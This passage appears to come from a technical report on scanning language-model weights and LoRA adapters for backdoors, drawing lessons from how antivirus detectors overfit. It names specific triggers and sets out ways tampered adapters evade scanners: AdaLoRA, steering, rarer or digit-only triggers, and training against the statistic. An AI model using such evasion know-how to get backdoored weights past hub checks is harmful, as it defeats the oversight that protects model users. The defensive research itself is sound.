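In an invented example, a common word scores 9 in the suspect model, and its scores in clean models have a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives it an unremarkable standardised score of 0.5. The word "ledger" scores only 3, but its scores in clean models have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so its standardised score is 8. Standardisation therefore ranks "ledger" above the common word, even though its raw score is much lower. The method also sets a minimum for the standard deviation, so that a token whose score happened to vary very little among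 a few clean models doesn't get an enormous standardised score by chance.

Khilar tested both rankings on three backdoored models, with everything else unchanged. He identified none of the triggers with the raw scores and all three with the standardised scores. The clean fine-tunes didn't have to be for the same task as the suspect model, which makes the method more practical for a hub.

The method examines every second layer from 0 to 8 and keeps each token's highest standardised score. It discards punctuation and word fragments shorter than three letters, then reports the highest-scoring token that remains. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it reported "ledger".

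The main test used ordinary backdoors, where the attacker made no attempt to avoid detection. The method named an exact token of the trigger phrase in all 14 models, 8 based on SmolLM2-360M and 6 on GPT-2-medium. The training data also included decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", that the model learned to follow with honest answers, so the method could not have succeeded just by finding a frequent phrase. It also succeeded on all 6 models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar leaves them out of the count because that model had learned the question-answering task poorly.

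These 14 models amount to fewer than 14 independent cases because they share six trigger phrases, and models with the same phrase differ only in the random start of their training. Khilar followed good practice for the SmolLM2 test by fixing the procedure first and then inventing four new phrases. The two GPT-2 phrases, however, had already appeared in experiments that helped decide which layers to scan.

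A named token is easier to act on than a score. An analyst can put "ledger" and likely completions before some questions and see whether the answers change. In another set of six backdoored models, deleting the recovered token from users' prompts cut the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05.

A hub can also use the same scores for the simpler task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor at all, by flagging any model whose highest standardised score exceeds the highest among clean models. At first this rule wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than the clean models used for comparison. After Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a common size, the rule flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that experiment. Six models is a small sample, however, and a hub will receive models trained with many different settings.

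General-purpose AI models can't yet replace a specialised statistic like this one. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave frontier models the weights of small networks as text, without letting them run code, and asked which network was poisoned. Astra, an OpenAI model, identified a language model poisoned during original training in all 10 runs, but one poisoned by later fine-tuning in only 7 of 10. The fine-tuned case is more relevant to a hub, and it is harder because the weights are closer to the clean model's. None of the AI models named the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

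Khilar acknowledges that the evidence is narrow. Khilar reports results for the full method only on models with up to half a billion parameters, while Llama-2-7B has about seven billion. For one model with 1.5 billion, Khilar computed only the raw scores, which didn't identify the trigger. All the backdoors concern one synthetic task, questions about capital cities, and have the same payload. The trigger appeared in 12.5 percent of the training examples, compared with 5 percent in PADBench and as little as 1 percent in the work of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. A rarer trigger might leave a weaker trace. A trigger made only of digits would escape the final filter, and an attacker who knows the statistic can train a backdoor that avoids it. All the suspect models were full fine-tunes, so it's also unknown whether the method would find a trigger in an adapter like the one for bookkeeping.

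## How antivirus signatures and learned classifiers overfit

Most of the near-perfect results for weight scanners come from tests on the same kinds of backdoor that the researchers used for calibration. Antivirus developers have been in the same position. A detector overfits when it relies on peculiarities of the examples it was built from and then fails on new ones. Byte signatures overfit almost by definition, since each one describes a piece of known malware. Classifiers trained on thousands of files also overfit, in ways that are harder to notice, although researchers hoped they would do better.

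### Choosing a byte signature

A signature scanner searches each file for byte sequences taken from known malware. A good signature appears in every copy of the malware and almost never in clean programs. Experts used to choose signatures by hand, but by the early 1990s new viruses were arriving too fast for this. Kephart's IBM patent, *Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*, first filed in 1993, describes a way to automate the choice.

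In this method, an analyst lets the virus infect decoy programs on an isolated machine, compares the copies and keeps only the bytes that stay the same. The method also discards data, such as text and constants, because a virus writer can easily change them. Every sequence of a chosen length in the remaining code, typically 12 to 36 bytes, becomes a candidate signature. The average signature in 1998 was 20 bytes long, according to *KiloGrams* (2019).

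The next step is to estimate how often each candidate would occur in clean software. Direct counting doesn't work well, because most 20-byte sequences are missing from any given collection of clean programs, including many that occur in programs outside it. Kephart instead counts much shorter sequences and combines their frequencies. For three bytes A, B and C, the estimate is

```
p(ABC) ≈ p(AB) × p(BC) / p(B)
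```

If AB starts at one position in 10,000, BC at one in 5,000 and B at one in 100, then ABC should start at about one in 500,000. Repeating the calculation extends the estimate to the whole signature. The method then picks from the candidates with the lowest estimates, provided those estimates are below a threshold.

An invented example shows why the length matters. Each row is a short stretch of a file, with bytes written as pairs of digits and letters:

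```
Virus, copy 1    5A 13  B9 4E 02 8D 77 C1  20 06
Virus, copy 2    08 F4  B9 4E 02 8D 77 C1  3B 90
New variant      6D 0A  B9 4E 03 8D 77 C1  19 F2
Clean program    33 70  B9 4E 5C 10 A8 0F  62 D5
```

The short signature B9 4E matches all four files, including the clean program. The six-byte signature B9 4E 02 8D 77 C1 avoids the false alarm but misses the new variant, which differs in one byte. A longer signature would be even more likely to miss the next variant. If each byte has an independent 2 percent chance of changing, a 12-byte signature still matches 78 percent of the time and a 36-byte signature 48 percent.

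The estimates also depend on the collection of clean programs. Kephart suggests updating the frequencies from time to time to cover popular programs built with new compilers, the tools that turn source code into machine code. He also observes that people tended to write viruses in assembly language, which is close to machine code, while most applications were written in higher-level languages. This made false alarms less likely, but a clean program written in assembly language would also have looked unusual, because the difference came from the language and not from malice.

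### Generic signatures and heuristics

Virus Bulletin, a trade magazine, noted in February 1994 that a scanner that looks for a fixed pattern can only defend against viruses that somebody has already analysed. One remedy is a generic signature, which covers several variants of a virus. In the example above, an analyst could replace the third byte with a wildcard that matches any value. The new signature, B9 4E ?? 8D 77 C1, matches both copies and the variant but not the clean program. The wildcard helps only if the analyst guesses which byte will change. Kephart also lets a scanner accept a fragment of a signature or a limited number of mismatched bytes, and recalculates the risk of false alarms each time.

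Heuristics look for traits, rather than particular bytes, that many malicious programs share. A scanner might add points if a program searches for other programs and writes to them, and raise an alarm if the total passes a threshold. This can catch new viruses, but installers and automatic updaters also write to other programs. Setting the points and the threshold therefore means trading missed viruses against false alarms, as does choosing the length of a signature. The method was contentious enough that Virus Bulletin ran a feature titled "Heuristics: for Better or for Worse?" in June 1994.

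### Classifiers trained on file features

Researchers can let a program learn the points from labelled files instead of having experts choose them. They were doing this for Windows programs by 2001, according to *Trident* (2026). In that early work, the best classifier was 97.1 percent accurate, compared with 49.3 percent for a simple signature method, as cited in *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification* (Raff, Zak and colleagues, 2016).

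Many later classifiers use the features of EMBER, a public dataset from 2017. *Trident* lists eight groups of these features, including the file's header, the functions it imports from Windows, its readable text and how often each byte value occurs. The 2018 version represents each file as 2,381 numbers. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) notes that a standard classifier trained on EMBER caught 92.9 percent of malware with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

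Learned malware classifiers work much like the weight scanners that reduce an adapter to a list of numbers. Training favors any feature that separates malware from clean files, whatever the reason. If the malware and the clean files come from different sources, features that identify the source will separate them just as well as features that show a file is malicious.

### Learning where a file came from

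Raff and colleagues trained classifiers on malware from a public collection and on clean files that came almost entirely from Microsoft Windows, as was common in earlier research. The classifiers used six-byte sequences as features. One was 99.6 percent accurate on new files from similar sources, but only 68 percent accurate on files from an industry partner, where guessing would have been 50 percent accurate.

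The most useful sequences included pieces of the text "Microsoft Corporation", which appears in most programs that come with Windows. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise Windows files and label everything else malware. It flagged about 40 percent of the clean programs from three other sources, which had been in its training data but were too few to influence the training much.

The same classifier caught 97 percent of the malware in another public collection. This is weak evidence that it generalises, because the collection contained only malware, and a classifier that labels every unfamiliar file as malware would also pass that test.

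Arp, Quiring and colleagues reproduced the problem with Android apps in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020). They trained a well-known type of detector on 10,000 clean apps from Google's app store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores. It caught 96 percent of the malware, but only 85 percent when the malicious apps also came from Google's store. In the first experiment, one of the five strongest signs of a clean app was the web address play.google.com. Accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 percent because most of the apps were clean, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the drop in detection.

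Build tools can also reveal whether a file came from the malware or the clean collection. Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, checked their data for such shortcuts before training. A file's compilation year separated malware from clean files with an AUC of 0.83, and the name of its build tool did so with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80. They removed these clues, along with library names, file paths and other details that differed between the collections. Restoring the details they had rewritten raised the AUC of one of their detectors by only about 0.001, so that detector did not need the shortcuts, at least on this test.

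Balancing the data may not be enough. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained a classifier on six datasets in which all the malware was packed (compressed or encrypted by a tool). The share of clean files that were packed rose from zero in the first dataset to 100 percent in the last, where being packed no longer distinguished malware. In every dataset, the most important features were still mostly traces of packing, details of the file's header or fragments of text. Mohammed and Zhang judged that 85 to 90 percent of these features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. That figure depends on their manual reading of each feature, but the classifier clearly found other shortcuts when being packed no longer identified malware.

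A shortcut can still be useful. Packing, for example, is some evidence of malware if malware is packed more often than clean software. But a scanner that relies on packing will also flag clean programs that are packed, and it will lose accuracy if malware authors pack less often.

### How common these mistakes are

Arp and colleagues describe ten pitfalls in security research that uses machine learning, three of which cover most of the failures above. Sampling bias means the data doesn't represent the files a detector will meet in use. Spurious correlations are accidental differences between the groups, such as the web address in the Android apps. An inappropriate baseline means researchers haven't compared a new method with suitable alternatives, including simple ones, so nobody can tell whether its complexity helps.

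They then reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, with two reviewers for each paper. Every paper had at least three pitfalls. Sampling bias affected 90 percent of the papers at least partly, and 73 percent used information in training that wouldn't be available in practice. The reviewers found clear spurious correlations in only 20 percent, but this is probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't tell whether a paper had any if it didn't try to explain its classifier's decisions. The papers discussed only 22 percent of their pitfalls.

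The reviewed work was not careless, and some pitfalls are hard to avoid because nobody has a representative sample of the world's malware. All 49 researchers who answered a survey about their reviewed papers accepted that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls.

A result can look stronger than it is when it isn't compared with a simple baseline. Arp and colleagues re-examined a neural network that finds security flaws in source code, and a simple linear classifier did better on the same data. Basciano and colleagues included simple baselines for their malware detector, which uses a language model with about eight billion parameters. The detector had an AUC of 0.9946, compared with 0.9901 for a linear classifier that used basic facts about each file and no language model, and 0.9956 for one that used the output of an off-the-shelf text-embedding model. At a false positive rate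 of 0.1 percent, the new detector caught 59 percent of the malware and the alternatives caught at most 47 percent, but that threshold depends on just six clean files.

Practice in the field does not seem to have improved much. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that met its criteria at leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found at least one of nine pitfalls in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7 percent of the pitfalls they contained. The list of pitfalls differs from that of Arp and colleagues, so comparing the two reviews doesn't show a trend, but the newer one covers research on the security of language models themselves, the field that weight scanners belong to. For Windows malware, *EXE-Bench* (2026) finds that evaluations still use datasets and thresholds too different for their results to be compared.

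### Three tests for any detector

Testing a detector on somebody else's dataset is a good start, but a failure can be hard to interpret. Vieira and colleagues trained a classifier on EMBER and a second public dataset. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the classifier caught 97.5 percent of the malware in its own test set and 96 percent in a collection from 2022. It caught 35 percent in SOREL-20M and 9 percent in a dataset of files that researchers had deliberately disguised. The malware, clean files and build tools may all differ between datasets, so it's unclear from these numbers alone why the classifier failed, and tests that change one thing at a time are more informative.

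Malware comes in families of related programs, and a random split usually puts members of the same family in both the training and the test data. Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) argue that an ideal detector should recognise families it has never seen, and they construct tests that keep whole families out of training. Near-copies cause a similar problem. Basciano and colleagues kept only one file from each group with identical executable code, which removed 80 percent of a widely used malware dataset.

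*Multifamily Malware Models* (2022) argues that a large mixture of unrelated samples blurs the line between malware and clean files, and that a classifier can learn more from clearly defined families. A detector for one family can be useful if its developers claim only that it detects that family. For weight scanners, a family could be a type of trigger or payload, but a hub can't list in advance all the types that uploaders might use. The five-number detector described earlier did poorly on this test.

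One test is to run the detector on clean files from a new source and count how many it flags. This requires no new malware, and it would have exposed the classifier that recognised Windows files. The threshold has to stay where the developers set it, because a hub has no labels with which to adjust it. Basciano and colleagues set their thresholds for a false positive rate of at most 1 percent, and in their main comparison the rates on clean files from other software were between 0.95 and 1.91 percent. For a weight scanner, the test should use harmless adapters from many unrelated uploaders, since adapters that one research team trained for an experiment may have a lot in common.

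To test a detector on a new build tool, developers keep a compiler or packer out of the training data and check whether the detector still works on files made with it. They need both clean and malicious files from that tool, or the tool alone will reveal the correct label. More varied training data may help, but it can also make detection worse. When Vieira and colleagues added the disguised files to their training data, the share of SOREL-20M malware that the same type of classifier caught fell from 35 to 6 percent.

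For a model, the build tool includes the training software, its settings and the training method. The two clean models trained with smaller steps were a mild test of how Khilar's detector handles a change in settings, and it passed only after rescaling. Switching from supervised fine-tuning to DPO or steering would be a much harder test.

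## Whether weight scanners generalise across training methods

Published weight scanners usually keep working when an adapter has an unfamiliar rank or comes from a close variant of LoRA, and they detect some types of backdoor that weren't in their training data. But they can perform worse than chance on weights produced by a very different training procedure. In three published experiments, clean weights mostly scored as more suspicious than tampered ones.

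Only one of the three experiments, Paul's, compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and steering. It is small and has a serious flaw, but it is the most direct evidence on whether weight scanners generalise across training methods.

### Paul's adapters

Paul made 38 adapters for a single model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten are healthy adapters, made by SFT on answers that human raters had preferred. Fourteen come from DPO with the raters' preferences swapped, so that training favoured the rejected answers. The raters had judged harmlessness for eight of these and helpfulness for the other six. Another ten come from steering, six meant to stop the model refusing requests and four meant to make it sycophantic. The remaining four come from a pilot study and are not used in the main analyses.

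Paul describes the DPO and steering adapters as "drifted". None of them has a trigger.

The classifier is a logistic regression that uses features from all 56 weight differences in an adapter. Some features measure the size of a change, and others measure its shape, meaning how evenly it is spread over its directions. For a third group, Paul took the strongest output directions of each weight difference and computed their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) to those of an average healthy adapter. Paul added these features late, after size failed to tell the two kinds of DPO apart in a pilot with six adapters (AUC 0.275).

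When every method in the test was also in the training data, the classifier perfectly separated healthy adapters from tampered ones (AUC 1.00 on 11 test adapters). It also reached 1.00 on all six pairings of the four main groups (healthy, DPO against harmlessness, DPO against helpfulness, and steering against refusals).

Paul then trained a classifier on only healthy and DPO adapters and tested it on the steering adapters, where its AUC was 0.00. The AUC was also 0.00 on the four sycophancy adapters, which Paul had kept out of all training.

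A classifier trained on some of the steering adapters had separated them from healthy ones perfectly, so the information needed to catch them was in the weights. The classifier trained on DPO adapters had learned a rule that didn't apply to steering adapters. Paul concludes that a monitor trained on DPO adapters is reliable only for flagging DPO adapters.

Paul explains the 0.00 by saying that every steering adapter scored as healthier than every DPO adapter. A hub would care more about how the steering adapters ranked against healthy ones, which Paul doesn't report separately. But Paul writes that such a classifier would label steering-based attacks as safe, so a hub would miss them whichever comparison the 0.00 reflects.

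### Why the scores reversed

DPO makes many small corrections, which add up to a change spread over many directions. For the steering adapters, Paul wrote one precomputed direction into the LoRA matrices at a chosen strength, so the change acts almost entirely along that direction, and doubling the strength doubles the change.

An invented example with one feature shows how this could reverse a classifier's scores. The stable rank of a matrix, one of the shape features, is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 4 for a matrix with four equal singular values and 1 for a matrix with only one. Suppose the healthy adapters have a stable rank of 3 and the DPO adapters have 4. The classifier learns that a higher stable rank is more suspicious and puts its threshold at 3.5:

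```
                 Stable rank    Score (stable rank − 3.5)    Distance from healthy
Healthy SFT           3                  −0.5                          0
Tampered DPO          4                   0.5                          1
Steering              1                  −2.5                          2
```

The steering adapter gets the lowest score, although it differs most from the healthy adapters. The last column shows that a rule based on distance from the healthy adapters, in either direction, would have flagged it first. Training does not push a classifier towards such a rule if all the tampered adapters in the training data lie on the same side of the healthy ones.

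Paul did not test this explanation, and one result fits it poorly. The number of directions in a change describes its shape, but in Paul's main classifier the direction features had about ten times the weight of the shape features. The reversal may therefore have depended more on where the steering changes pointed than on how many directions they had.

The steering adapters also didn't work, because at every strength Paul tried, they made the model repeat tokens and produce incoherent text. Llama Guard, a small model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, labelled 99.4 percent of this output unsafe, but GPT-4o judged none of 300 answers harmful. The AUC of 0.00 therefore comes from broken models, not from working attacks that the classifier missed. A hub could reject such an adapter after a single prompt.

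Paul acknowledges that the faulty conversion from steering to LoRA may have caused the reversal, and that a method that left the model working might not cause it. The experiment still disproves any claim that this kind of classifier recognises harmful changes in general, but it doesn't establish that an attacker could evade one by switching to steering.

### Harm or training method

The perfect separation of healthy adapters from DPO adapters has another possible explanation, which is clear from a count of the adapters in the main groups:

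| Training method | Healthy | Tampered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10 | 0 |
| DPO | 0 | 14 |
| Steering | 0 | 10 |

Every healthy adapter came from SFT and every tampered one came from another method, so a classifier that recognised only the training method would also have scored 1.00. The malware classifier that learned to recognise files from Microsoft Windows had the same problem. Many honest developers use DPO to make models more helpful, and Paul's classifier might flag all of their adapters. Testing this would require healthy DPO adapters and tampered SFT adapters, and the study has neither.

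Paul's behavioural tests somewhat support this suspicion. On average, the healthy adapters complied with 11.2 percent of 330 harmful requests, compared with 26.6 percent for the adapters trained against harmlessness and 15.3 percent for those trained against helpfulness. The last figure is only slightly above the healthy one, yet the classifier gave DPO adapters of both kinds a tampering probability of about 0.999. The classifier's scores and harmful compliance had a rank correlation of 0.72 across 24 adapters, but Paul notes that this mostly reflects the gap between the healthy group and the rest. Training against helpfulness may have done damage that a test of harmful requests can't measure, but the classifier's near-certainty was still not a measure of harm.

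The comparison between the two kinds of DPO doesn't have this flaw. Both groups used the same method and settings, and differed only in which preferences Paul had swapped. The classifier separated them perfectly, so the weights contained information about the training data and not just the method. This information was spread across the adapter. Features from the query projections alone gave an AUC of 0.50, those from the value projections gave 0.83, and the two together gave 1.00.

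However, that test included only five adapters. If three belonged to one group and two to the other, a random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in ten. Better evidence comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, without using labels. Paul applied it to the full weight differences of the DPO adapters. The first component separated the two kinds of adapter perfectly and was unrelated to training length, which showed up in the second component.

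Even this may be easier than it looks. All the DPO runs used 200 training examples and the same random seed, and the adapters in each group differ mainly in how long they trained, from 50 to 2,000 steps. If each group reused one set of 200 examples, as the description suggests, its adapters are nearly snapshots of a single training run. A test adapter then has near-copies in the scanner's training data, as when malware from one family ends up on both sides of a random split. The result would show that a scanner can tell from the weights which of two small datasets a model was trained on. Paul would need several independent datasets for each purpose to show that a scanner can identify the purpose of the training.

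### Ranks and LoRA variants

PADBench, Sun and colleagues' adapter collection, allows much larger tests. Pitzalis and colleagues used it to evaluate Z-PEFT, their detector based on statistics for each attention head. They repeatedly left one kind of adapter out of training and tested the detector only on that kind. Sun and colleagues had run similar tests on PEFTGuard, their neural network.

The AUCs on adapters of a kind that wasn't in the training data were:

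| Kind of adapter left out | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar rank | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.995 to 1.00 |
| A close LoRA variant | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| One of four attacks on a news classifier | 0.91 to 0.99 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| The Alpaca attack | 0.64 | not tested |

Both detectors work well on adapter ranks they were not trained on. When Z-PEFT was trained on eight ranks and tested on the ninth, its AUC was at least 0.98 except at the largest rank, 2,048, where it was 0.96. PEFTGuard, trained only on rank 256, correctly classified at least 96 percent of the adapters at each of the other ranks tested, from 8 to 2,048. An uploader is therefore unlikely to escape either detector just by choosing an unusual rank.

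But these tests varied only the rank, not the attack or base model. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on a broad mixture of attacks, datasets and LoRA variants, its AUC on adapters of a rank missing from the training data was 0.887, even though the mixture included the same attack at other ranks. A hub would need to train its scanner on such a mixture, so 0.887 may be the more realistic figure.

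The close variants are QLoRA, which compresses the base model during training to save memory; LoRA+, which trains the two thin matrices at different speeds; and DoRA, which adjusts the length and direction of weights separately. Z-PEFT also did well when ordinary LoRA was the variant left out. All these methods optimise similar matrices by similar steps, which may explain why a detector trained on some of them works on the others.

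Unlike ordinary LoRA, AdaLoRA writes the weight difference as a product of three matrices, the middle one holding the singular values, and removes the less important values during training. The spectrum of a finished adapter therefore depends on this pruning as well as on the data. Pitzalis and colleagues found that stable rank dominated Z-PEFT's decisions on AdaLoRA adapters, unlike its decisions on most other groups. If pruning changes the normal stable rank, a rule learned on ordinary LoRA can easily misclassify AdaLoRA adapters.

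The AdaLoRA results are stronger evidence of reversal than Paul's. The clean and backdoored adapters both came from AdaLoRA, a working fine-tuning method, so the detectors could not succeed or fail by detecting AdaLoRA itself. The two detectors also differ greatly in design, since one uses statistics of singular values and the other uses the full matrices. Both detected AdaLoRA backdoors perfectly when their training data included some.

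The same set of PADBench adapters fooled both detectors, so the two failures are not independent findings. The AdaLoRA backdoors were also weak and rarely responded to their triggers.

All of this concerns how an adapter stores and updates its weights, not the training method. Whichever LoRA variant they used, the adapters in PADBench were trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on examples with the desired answers attached. PADBench therefore can't show whether a scanner trained on SFT backdoors would recognise one made with DPO. But if switching to AdaLoRA can reverse the scores within SFT, it would be unwise to assume that a scanner will still work when the training method changes.

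### Unfamiliar attacks

An uploader can change the trigger as well as the training method. Four of PADBench's attacks make a model that sorts news articles label any triggered article as "World". Their triggers are a rare word, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and a biblical style.

Sun and colleagues first trained PEFTGuard on one of these attacks and tested it on the other three. Over the 12 combinations, the average AUC was 0.82, but the average accuracy was 57 percent, and guessing would give 50. For example, the detector trained on fixed sentences had an AUC of 0.965 on biblical style but an accuracy of 64 percent. It ranked nearly all the backdoored adapters above the clean ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place, and a hub would not be able to correct it.

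In the same test, Z-PEFT had an average AUC of 0.87. Training on three attacks and testing on the fourth raised the average to 0.943, with AUCs of 0.989 for biblical style, 0.949 for fixed sentences, 0.926 for rare words and 0.910 for sentence structure. Pitzalis and colleagues report that PEFTGuard averaged 0.84 on this harder task, but they stopped its training after 24 hours and almost three passes through the data. Sun and colleagues had already averaged 0.96 on the same four attacks, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99, by adding a training objective and averaging the weights of three classifiers. So Z-PEFT takes much less computation to train, but there is little reason to think it generalises better to new attacks.

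A hub needs a low false positive rate, and an AUC of 0.943 doesn't guarantee good detection at such a rate. If the scores of clean and backdoored adapters followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC would catch about 46 percent of the backdoored adapters while flagging 1 percent of the clean ones. Real scores may not have this shape, and Pitzalis and colleagues don't report detection at a fixed false positive rate. Their accuracy figures can't substitute for this, because the researchers set each threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test, which a hub would not know.

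The Alpaca attack was much harder for Z-PEFT to detect, with an AUC of 0.635. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the detector would catch about 3 percent of these adapters at a 1 percent false positive rate. The attack is conventional, with a single odd word, "SolidGoldMagikarp", as its trigger and toxic text as its payload. The training data for this test included other backdoors triggered by rare words and others that produced toxic text, but not this combination.

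Someone who read descriptions of the attacks would probably not have predicted this failure, because Alpaca sounds like one of the easier cases. If attacks with similar descriptions don't produce similar weights, a hub can't use a list of covered triggers and payloads to predict which new backdoors its scanner will catch.

### The baseline that failed at everything

In tests by Pitzalis and colleagues, the five-number detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues appeared not to generalise to unfamiliar attacks. Its average AUC on these attacks was close to chance, at 0.48 when the detector was trained on one attack and 0.47 when it was trained on three.

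In the same comparison, the detector also did badly when Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attack, with AUCs of 0.45 for rare words, 0.41 for sentence structure and 0.64 for biblical style. This suggests that its poor results on unfamiliar backdoors are more likely due to PADBench not suiting it than to a problem with transfer between attacks.

The two sets of adapters differ in ways that affect the five numbers. The detector expects four projections, but PADBench provides only the query and value projections, so half of the input is missing. The original adapters also had the whole backdoor in layer 21, the layer the detector reads. PADBench's adapters change all 32 layers of the model, so any one layer may contain little of the backdoor.

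The ranks differ too. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used rank 16 and warned in the first version of their paper that at higher ranks, such as 32, the backdoor blends into the ordinary changes made by fine-tuning. Their later tests found only a modest effect between ranks 8 and 32. The news adapters in PADBench have rank 256, far above that range. The base model and the payload also differ, and nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

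So the near-chance result shows that the detector depends on a particular arrangement of layers and projections, and uploaders are free to choose a different one. It is almost no evidence of whether the five statistics generalise from one attack to another. The later version, with 20 numbers per adapter, might do better, but it also requires all four projections.

### Earlier evidence from TrojAI

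Concern about generalisation predates LoRA. TrojAI, the research programme that Reese and colleagues describe, ran competitions in which teams submitted backdoor detectors and the organisers tested them on hidden models, with a new collection of models for each round. The organisers later compared three rounds on image classifiers, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, by running each round's detectors on the models from the other two rounds.

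Most detectors that did well in their own round did worse on models from other rounds. The best detectors from August 2020 generalised a little to the December models, and one team's did poorly on the February models. A team that succeeded in December did poorly on both other rounds. One team's later submissions also worked well on the August 2020 models and fairly well on the December models, which Reese and colleagues count as progress, but the team had already worked with models from the earlier rounds. Running an old detector on newer models is a better test, and those results were mostly poor.

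The organisers also looked for overfitting within a round. One team's early submissions in February 2021 did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones, which suggests that the detector had stopped memorising particular models.

These results are historical and don't measure how well today's scanners perform. The models were image classifiers, and some of the detectors ran them to search for triggers instead of examining their weights. Even so, the pattern resembles the one seen in the previous section's malware classifiers.

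Another part of the programme tested weights alone. One method selected the most informative weights, subtracted those of a reference model and applied a linear classifier, which the researchers retrained for each round. Its AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00 in five rounds but 0.52 in a sixth, where another team's detector reached 0.93. The type of task doesn't explain the failure, because the method had succeeded in another round that also involved finding objects in images. A version of the method can transfer to a new trigger, at least when everything else stays the same. In a controlled test on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, it reached AUCs of up to 0.99 even when the training and test models had different triggers.

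Reese and colleagues report in their executive summary that weight analysis works best on small models with clean references for comparison, and gets much worse on large, complex ones, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Some later work supports this. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, one weight statistic's AUC fell from 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to about 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter one.

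But scanners can still work on large models. PEFTGuard was more than 99 percent accurate on a 13-billion-parameter model, and Z-PEFT had an AUC of 0.998 on the same one. Both had been trained on many labelled adapters for that model, and the attack was the same in training and testing. In a larger model, a single simple statistic may miss a backdoor that a classifier trained on many similar examples can still detect. A hub lacks those examples when an uploader uses a new attack or training method.

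### Backdoors made in the laboratory

Researchers made all the tampered adapters in these tests. Sun and colleagues trained every backdoored adapter in PADBench themselves, Pitzalis and colleagues reused them, and Paul and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made their own. None of these studies tested a scanner on a backdoored model that a stranger had uploaded to a hub. The five malicious models from the Malspark scan aren't examples either, because their harmful content was outside the weights.

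Malware researchers can collect suspicious programs and confirm that some are malicious by examining the code, but an analyst who tests a suspicious adapter without knowing the trigger may see only normal behaviour. Finding backdoored models on a hub would require a detector that already works on them. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such models are rare, and it leaves researchers without examples of the triggers, payloads and training methods that real attackers would choose.

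Sun and colleagues made their clean and backdoored adapters in a laboratory with the same software and base models, so their classifier had fewer chances to learn irrelevant differences than one trained on malware from one source and clean programs from another. But this uniformity also makes the collection unrepresentative. For instance, every attack in PADBench puts the trigger in 5 percent of the training examples, while an attacker could choose any other share. Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for backdoors that differ substantially from those in the collection.

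Laboratory tests are better at disproving a claim than at establishing one. The AdaLoRA results refute the idea that these detectors have learned a universal sign of backdoors, even if no attacker ever uses AdaLoRA. Success on four known attacks doesn't show that the detectors would catch a fifth, and the Alpaca result suggests they might miss it.

Laboratory experiments could also remove some of the uncertainty about training methods. Researchers could fill the empty cells in the table of Paul's adapters by making healthy and tampered adapters with both SFT and DPO. They could then train a scanner on adapters from one method and test it on adapters from the other. They would need many independent datasets for each cell and would have to check that the models still worked.

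False alarms are the one thing researchers can study on real uploads without waiting for an attack. If a scanner flagged 5 percent of thousands of adapters from unrelated uploaders, either tampering would be very common or most of the alarms would be false, and analysts could examine a sample to find out which. All four studies measured false alarms on clean adapters that researchers had made for the purpose, and none reports a test on real uploads.

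## Changes of form that keep the function

Two files can look different and still do the same thing. Malware authors have long disguised their programs this way to escape signatures, but honest developers also change the form of their programs, for example to make them smaller. People who share models change their form when they round the weights or merge an adapter into its base model. A scanner has to recognise tampering in all these forms without treating an unusual form as a sign of tampering.

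### Encrypted and polymorphic viruses

The first viruses to infect program files attached identical copies of themselves, so one signature could find every copy. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997), written from an antivirus developer's perspective, describes how virus writers responded by encrypting the virus, usually with a different key for each infection. In Nachenberg's example, a key of 1 moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet, so VIRUS becomes WJSVT, and a key of 2 turns it into XKTWU. A signature taken from one encrypted copy doesn't match the other, though both contain the same instructions.

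But a computer can't execute encrypted instructions, so each copy also needed a short routine to decrypt the rest. This routine was the same in every copy, and antivirus researchers took their signatures from it. It often had only 10 to 15 distinct bytes, and such short signatures sometimes matched clean programs. To check a match, the scanner tried to decrypt the code with a few simple schemes that virus writers often used.

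Polymorphic viruses also vary the decryption routine. Each carries a mutation engine that writes a new routine for every infection, and according to Nachenberg, some engines could produce "billions of billions of billions" of routines. Scanners therefore had no fixed string of bytes to search for. Antivirus companies wrote a separate detection program for each engine, but these programs took skill to write and slowed the scanner down. They also raised false alarms, because the routines could resemble legitimate code.

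### Emulation and packers

By 1997 several companies had a better method, emulation, which Nachenberg calls generic decryption. The scanner runs the suspect program on a simulated computer, where it can't damage the real one. If the program is infected, the virus decrypts itself as it would on a real machine. At regular intervals, the scanner looks for ordinary signatures in the parts of the simulated memory that have changed. This works however complex the encryption is, because the virus does the decrypting.

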